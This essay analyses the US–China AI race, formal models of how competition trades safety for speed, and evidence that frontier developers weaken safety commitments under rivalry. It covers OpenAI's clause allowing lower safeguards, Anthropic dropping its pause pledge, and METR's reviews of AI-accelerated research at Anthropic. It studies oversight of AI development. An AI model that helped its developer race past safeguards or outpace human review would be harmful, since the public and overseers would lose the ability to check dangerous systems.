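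Those who think the race is real point to what a lead could bring. In 2024 the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts. The argument depends on AI that can improve itself. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow until the other side could not catch up. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish and that chips and electricity will be the bottleneck. That forecast has become harder to rely on as developers hand more of their research to AI.

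The better reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China's military gains from civilian AI progress even if Beijing never plans for AGI. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA asks for commercial Chinese models by name, including DeepSeek's models for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". Most AI chips exported to China will do civilian work, so American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* goes too far in concluding that any export of advanced AI chips to China supports its military.

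Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is also becoming outdated. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does mention, in cautious terms, exploring paths to general AI. The sceptics are right that American claims about Chinese intentions went beyond the evidence, but they are less convincing when they infer that China's progress poses little military threat.

### Three contests called a race

**Adoption across the economy** is not an arms race, because a Chinese factory that uses AI well does not make an American one less productive. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI, leaves out AGI and concentrates on using AI in industry. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than having the most capable model, because of industry constraints and government policy. China and the United States do compete directly to sell their technology abroad,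 but this is an ordinary, if intense, trade rivalry. The stakes of adoption are still high over decades. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890 output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late, and that military power shifted accordingly.

The American and Chinese militaries are competing over AI, and "security dilemma" describes this competition better than "arms race". Each wants an advantage over the other, and there is some evidence that each responds to the other's strengths. There is no proof of an abnormal build-up on both sides, because China's spending is hidden and the largest American sums have not arrived. Scharre accepts the phrase "arms race in speed", borrowed from biology, for a contest in which each side automates more decisions to keep up with the other. Such a contest could be dangerous even if spending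 were quite modest, so small budgets are not very reassuring.

Competition over **the most capable models** comes closest to a race in the everyday sense. Lynch reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. The two countries' models had traded the top ranking several times since early 2025. The lead may have changed since March, and the rankings leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

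The gap is small partly because followers copy the leaders. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson add that Anthropic has documented Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. Copying helps to explain how China stays close even though, by Lynch's figures, private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times as large in the United States as in China. A narrow gap is therefore weak evidence of how hard the Chinese government is trying.

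Companies are the main competitors, and the fiercest rivalry may be among the American ones. The US government has joined in by restricting chips, but an arms race between the US and Chinese governments would probably require Beijing to pool China's scarce computing power for a national project. Transformer finds no concerted move to do so.

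## What do formal models say about racing and safety?

Competition between companies or states raises risk only if it makes them less careful or makes them move too fast for safety work to keep up. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when that would happen. The models can show which assumptions an argument about racing depends on, though not what real developers do. Some of them have opposite results because they differ in one assumption.

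### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

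The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity (e). In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), an enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's victory is 40% as bad to a team as a disaster, and an enmity of 1 means that it is just as bad.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety level (s) by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.5. If both teams choose 0.5, neither can do better by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium), and the chance of disaster is 50%.

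With n teams, the balance is at s = μ/(e × n), as long as that is below 1. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team expects to win only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness hurts it less.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for a few cases:

| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
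|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them, and less likely when skill matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a narrow lead is dangerous.

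In the third row, however, where enmity is low and skill matters little, full public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than between two.

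Later work casts doubt on the information result. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes research in which revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The original model also has each team choose once, without seeing the others' choices. Real developers watch each other and adjust, as did the participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

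### Adding time, computing power and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers over a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period.

Each developer divides its computing power between capability research (50% in the baseline), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). The period lasts 18 months in the baseline. Better models speed up research, so the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

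The danger at any moment is a hazard rate, λ, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F, and k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the baseline share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

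A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. The drawback is that it also spends more months at each level.

It is also surprisingly hard to slow down much. If a developer gives a share x of its computing power to capability research, it finishes after T months, where:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

The baseline has x₀ = 50% and T₀ = 18 months. Gan sets ε to 0.5, so that four times the research computing only doubles the pace, and γ to ln 2/12, because research capacity doubles every year even at a constant share. Now halve the research share to 25%:

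1. e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.83.
2. (50/25)^0.5 is 1.41, and 1.41 × 1.83 is 2.59.
3. Adding 1 gives 3.59, so T = 12 × log₂(3.59), or 22.1 months.

Halving the research share delays a developer by only about four months. One reason is that the lost computing power was the least productive. The other is that total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches the later, harder stages.

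The three developers race to win a prize for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of some value and one also wins the prize. Finishing early raises a developer's chance of winning, from one third if all three finish together to 55% if it finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other.

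In Gan's model, a racing developer accepts an extra month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profit. Another 0.005 arises because the developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, since its rivals bear the rest. The remaining 0.075 comes from the prize for winning the race.

A rule that sets the same research share for everyone removes the last two parts. All three competitors finish together, so nobody's odds of winning change, and the industry takes all the hazard into account. A month of delay is then worth accepting if it lowers cumulative hazard by as little as 0.0025, about one thirty-third of the reduction needed when they race.

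| Arrangement (safety share 5%) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

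The common rule is close to a halt. A research share of 0.06% completes the work in 69 months only because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time. If that growth stopped, most of the progress would stop too. The fourth row applies to a government that would accept at most a year's delay, and the chance of catastrophe there is still 47%.

The rule also maximises the companies' joint value, not social welfare. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a reason for more caution, and the benefits people would miss by waiting, which are a reason for less.

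### Why restraint and audits do not stop the race

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. Most of this smaller reduction comes from the careful developer nearly eliminating its own share of the danger, and little comes from its rivals slowing down. A joint promise to slow down would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up once the others had slowed.

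Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Each signatory gains as much as before by arriving early, so in the model the accord does not slow the race.

Audits can still lower risk by making developers put more computing power into safety. If every racing developer must put 25% of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The developers offset part of the benefit by raising the share they use for research to 75%, which leaves none for customers. Under a common rule with the same 25% for safety, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

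If audits instead make safety research more productive, developers speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. For example, a 25% rise in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but the chance falls only to 66% because they speed up.

A drop from 75% to 53.6% is large, so the model gives little reason to reject audits and more reason not to rely on them alone. The model doesn't represent what auditors do. An auditor that could block a dangerous AI system would in effect limit speed, and the result about audits would not cover that case.

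In Gan's model, openness could replace the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the same pace as under the rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. This omission matters a great deal because Chinese developers are close behind American ones.

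### How far to trust the numbers

The figures in the table's racing row are mostly inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements, not estimates from data. Gan also assumes the 50% research share and adjusts how much the prize depends on speed until racing developers choose that share. The model therefore calculates how much the chance of catastrophe would change under other rules if the starting figures were right, but it doesn't predict that racing leads to a 75% chance.

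Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The best common research share rises to 0.72%, which shortens the takeoff from 69 months to about 48 under the arrival equation.

The main cause of racing also changes with the level of danger. Gan removes the prize and the uncounted hazard in both possible orders and averages the results. By this measure, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case but only 44% in the 25% case. At the lower level of danger, more of the gap comes from developers ignoring the risk they impose on one another.

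If the risk is below about 11.8%, the model no longer fits its starting point. Impatience and the uncounted hazard are then enough to push developers past a 50% research share, whatever the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk below that limit, at 5% to 10%. The comparison is loose because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed and the surveys do not. Still, for a reader who accepts the survey figures, the model's results about the prize are unreliable.

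The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models instead of from training stronger ones. In those cases, delay adds so much exposure that it improves safety less. Racing can continue even when the fit fails. If Gan keeps the pull of the prize at its baseline strength and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, developers race harder and put 95% of their computing power into research.

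All of these results depend on the assumption that time produces safety knowledge. If safety research taught nothing, there would be no slowdown, either among the racers or under the common rule. Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power, so even a developer that neglects safety learns from waiting. This assumption favors delay, and the model includes no evidence for it.

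The model's other weakness is that customers receive 45% of the computing power in the baseline but bring in no revenue, so it cannot show how rapid growth in AI use would affect the race. Paying customers could slow the race by competing with researchers for computing power, or speed it up by providing money to buy more.

### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because the two developers in their model can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development. A disaster that would end both developers' profits is possible only when the leading developer's capability exceeds what safety work can handle.

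The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is how strongly a developer's own progress raises its profit and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit. Below the lower cutoff, the developers race. Between the cutoffs, both racing and keeping pace with safety progress are stable. Above the upper cutoff, keeping pace is stable but perpetual racing is not, because a leader does better by slowing to the speed of safety progress for a while before racing again, even if its rival always races.

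To illustrate, let α = 2 and β = 1, and suppose the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is ahead of safety.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Cutoffs | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Racing or keeping pace |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Keeping pace |

In this model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because a developer that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. Higher risk and greater patience also make restraint easier.

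Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose rivals see a developer's progress only when it releases a model six months later, and working safely is half as fast as racing. A developer that secretly races then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range of risk, developers can sustain restraint only if this lag is short. At high risk they can sustain it whatever the lag, but mutual racing also becomes stable again, however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, so that rivals learn of progress before release.

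*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a developer that stops racing cannot start again. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If they find out slowly enough, both can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain eventually. The same happens if each thinks its rival is too likely to be one that never stops.

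In that paper's model, better monitoring can cause an agreement between developers to fail. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection tempts each developer to wait until the other has stopped. Very fast detection would restore the agreement.

These results apply to developers that meet repeatedly and can use information about each other to reward restraint. They don't contradict the warning by Armstrong and colleagues about information, because the teams in that model choose only once and can use what they know only to judge how hard they must compete. Repeated interaction is closer to reality, though a leader may still cut corners on learning that a rival is just behind.

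Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the bleakest conclusion: the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of catastrophe and π the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

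The catastrophe hurts both players equally, so it doesn't affect whether a player prefers to lead or follow. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π. If I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, each player wants to deploy first once V passes 20, although deployment loses money on average until V reaches 120. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020.

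A player who believes its own system is safer has an even stronger reason to hurry. With the same figures, if a player thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, the extra safety it expects is worth 10. That equals the whole cost of deploying, so the player would deploy AI of almost any value. Here, fear of catastrophe speeds up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's.

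The argument depends on the follower's payoff. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will still deploy, and the danger will be just as great. If waiting sometimes led the rival to wait as well, the follower's chance of catastrophe would be lower than the leader's, and D would no longer cancel out. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates this, because under deterrence a state that holds its fire can expect to survive. Tan's result applies to the last days of a race that nobody can monitor, but it is a poor guide to the years before.

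*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and finds that two self-interested states may both pause if they think losing control would be costly enough. This can happen under a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller. Each state is most tempted to sprint when the two are almost level. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk and pausing none, which favours the pause. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

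### Where public money would enter

Most of these models do not include government spending. Jensen and colleagues study subsidies for computing power, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider a publicly backed developer. The other papers do not derive a link between public spending and any term in their models, so applying those models to public spending requires an inference.

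**A larger prize** encourages racing. In Gan's model, raising the prize from half to three quarters of the industry's value increases research to its 95% ceiling and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. Lowering the prize to a quarter instead reduces the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

We can infer from Gan's formula that whether a government contract adds to the prize for leading depends on its terms. If contracts doubled the leader's prize, a racing developer would accept a month's delay only if it cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.108, up from 0.083, and research would again hit its ceiling. If contracts doubled the value that every surviving developer keeps regardless of who leads, the required cut would fall to 0.058 and the race would slow. The Pentagon wants the newest models within 30 days of release, which looks more like a prize for being ahead. Steady purchases from several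 suppliers would slow the race.

Military spending might also raise enmity, since losing to a hostile army is worse than losing to a rival company. This too is an inference, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity always increases the danger.

**Adding competitors** raises risk in nearly every case. Gan finds this for one to five developers, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it from safety to speed. Public money that brings in new competitors would therefore usually raise risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make an exception for a government project designed to put safety before speed, which could also lead private rivals to behave more carefully (UChicago Harris, 2026). A military project meant to get ahead would not qualify.

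**More computing power** can raise or lower safety. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if making a system safe becomes much harder as it grows more capable. In their model, this happens when θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%, is greater than α/β. α measures how well safety responds to extra computing, and β measures how well performance does.

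If both are 0.5 and developers double the computing they use for safety and for performance, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29% when θ = 2 and rise by 19% when θ = 0.5. Nobody knows the true value of θ for advanced AI.

In the same model, a small subsidy to a single developer can make the race more dangerous by making the competitors more evenly matched. A very large one puts the favoured developer so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead, and the chance of disaster can fall almost to zero. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. The extra resources can also improve safety when there are few companies, but the effect on risk reverses above a critical number.

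**Funded safety research** has the most consistent effect. It would raise g in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which favours restraint, and safety knowledge in Gan's, where racing developers offset only about a third of the benefit or less. Neither model specifies who pays for the research, so it is an inference that public money would have these effects. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also give a reason to fund checks on AI systems in use. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result, so companies profit from deploying unchecked AI while others bear the risk. They recommend treating verification as a public good.

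The direction of public spending's effect is easier to judge than its size. The Pentagon's 2027 request, which has no separate figure for testing, would act mainly through computing power and the prize for winning the race. But American agencies have recently committed about $2.9 billion a year to AI contracts, while the country's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, so federal purchases probably have little effect on how fast the leading developers move. A safety budget of a few billion dollars could matter more, because private spending on safety is presumably far smaller than private spending on computing.

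## Do developers cut safety when rivals press them?

Frontier developers have weakened some safety promises and cited competition as a reason. There is less evidence that they have cut the safety work itself, and in August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks at considerable cost. An experiment with members of the public suggests that people tend to copy a careless rival, though the stakes were only a few pounds.

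### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, knowing the other's earlier choices. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also immediately paid 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

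The player whose company was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules imply these average earnings, in units, for a game of nine rounds, the expected length:

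| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe (each player) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe (each player) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The rival who is always Safe in that case | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At the two higher risk levels, the players do far better if both are careful. But a player can beat a careful rival with just one Unsafe move, which carries little risk even when the maximum risk is 90%.

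This may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people with a taste for gambling would choose Unsafe more often, and the data did not support that either. They added the 10% group later. It chose Unsafe somewhat more often according to the paper's tables, but a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

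The main findings come from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if a rival had just chosen Unsafe than if not. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned, the effect was smaller, raising a 50% chance to roughly 57%, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

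The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Copying a rival is therefore a better-supported explanation than fear of falling behind.

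Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about companies. Every player had a rival, so it can't show that people take more risks with competition than without it. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Companies also have regulators, reputations and many people involved in each decision, any of which could make them more careful than someone playing for £2. The experiment is best treated as a reason to look for copying in the companies' own records.

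### What safety policies say about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and weaker protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

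Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when the framework came out. The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of a less careful rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and a rival released a dangerous model whose safeguards scored 3. OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might rule that out, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met.

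Under another part of the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. That part doesn't require an announcement, so a rival's release could affect a decision without outsiders knowing.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Using it under the company's own rules would mean saying so publicly.

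In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

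Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes there that "this situation has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before any rival had forced the choice. Gan's model also weakens the argument, since one developer slowing down alone still lowered the risk somewhat.

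The current policy commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. The commitment doesn't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

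GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The company also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers still think the company broke its word. Both points are fair. Existing models were no less protected immediately after the change, but the old promise was meant for a more dangerous situation that had not yet come.

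### Testing time and outside review

What companies do before a release matters more than what they promise, but there is little good public evidence about it. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 came out in 2023. That is consistent with competition reducing the time spent on testing. But automated tests can do in days what once took people weeks, so a shorter review isn't necessarily worse.

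Staffing is even harder to judge. A count of safety researchers would need a common definition of safety work, since the same engineer may make a model both more useful and harder to misuse. The count would also need to be compared with the company's total staff, because a safety team that doubles while the company triples makes up a smaller share of it.

Outside reviews are more informative because the reviewer can disagree in public. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

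Anthropic's policy now sets rules for such reviews. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see the report with only legally necessary redactions. This improves scrutiny, but the same policy removed the promise to pause. Across the industry, however, Stanford's index of how openly companies describe their models has fallen.

### Faster research at Anthropic

Safety work can also fall behind without anyone cutting it, if models improve faster than safety work does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether that is happening. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

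The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many tests of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models.

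*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains step by step why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

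1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

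Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The calculation depends heavily on the second step, and Cotra calls her result very uncertain.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible main cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models, and that the filing doesn't specify which models or how much acceleration. A document about Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, says the company does not consider that model to meet the threshold.

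Anthropic may have crossed the threshold before it noticed. Its August report put the acceleration at less than double, but METR calculated 1.97, just under that, from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low at that point.

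Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. Under its earlier policy, the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, invest in ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment more systematically. This is the first serious test of the weaker policy, and the results are not yet known.

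Faster progress also makes a fixed testing period less adequate. At 1.9 times the old pace, an eleven-week review spans as much progress as about 21 weeks did before. AI can speed up safety research too, but some checks still take calendar time, such as watching how a model behaves in use or having outside experts read a report.

### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 is the best evidence that a leading developer will slow down voluntarily. It followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned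 training run was still on hold when the pause ended.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release was delayed by several weeks and that OpenAI then gave access only to a small group that included the US government.

A written commitment seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's framework required it to pause development at the critical level until it had worked out further protections. OpenAI could have argued, as Anthropic had six months earlier, that stopping alone was useless while rivals continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of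 its own models over hacking risks.

Still, the pause lasted only two weeks and came after an attack that had already embarrassed the company. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in preventing another attack, since business customers will not give agents access to their systems if they think the developer can't control them. As in Uber's case, that interest gives the company a reason to be careful, but a weaker one for disasters that would ruin careful and careless companies alike.

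Lack of money does not explain weak safety measures at the largest developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in late October. But Anthropic had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times as much, and a long pause would threaten the revenue needed to pay for it. Growth has therefore given Anthropic more money for safety but also a stronger reason not to pause.

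### Which pressure is it?

The evidence is strongest for pressure from commercial rivals, because the companies describe it in their own policies and filings. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to competitors if it does not use AI to speed up its research. Anthropic also told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In this case, rivalry directly limited what the public could learn about a safety question, although withholding that information might also slow the race.

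These statements are partly self-serving, because a company that wanted to move fast anyway can blame its competitors. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly.

Competition with China is less clearly linked to weaker safeguards. Developers cite China when they lobby, but neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's names it as a reason to relax safeguards, though OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases would cover Chinese developers as well as American ones. Anthropic's policy mentions hostile states mainly because they might steal its models, which is a reason to strengthen security. Fear of China could therefore speed up development while also improving security against theft.

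There is even less evidence that government customers have caused developers to test less before release. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models puts more pressure on its own checks than on the developer's, since the model is already on sale. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House of its plans when it delayed Astra. Anthropic refused some military terms and accepted the loss of federal business.

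## Does wider use bring more failures?

Wider use has brought more documented failures, but through 2025 they rose more slowly than the number of users. The 2026 counts are climbing faster, partly because editors are catching up on older cases.

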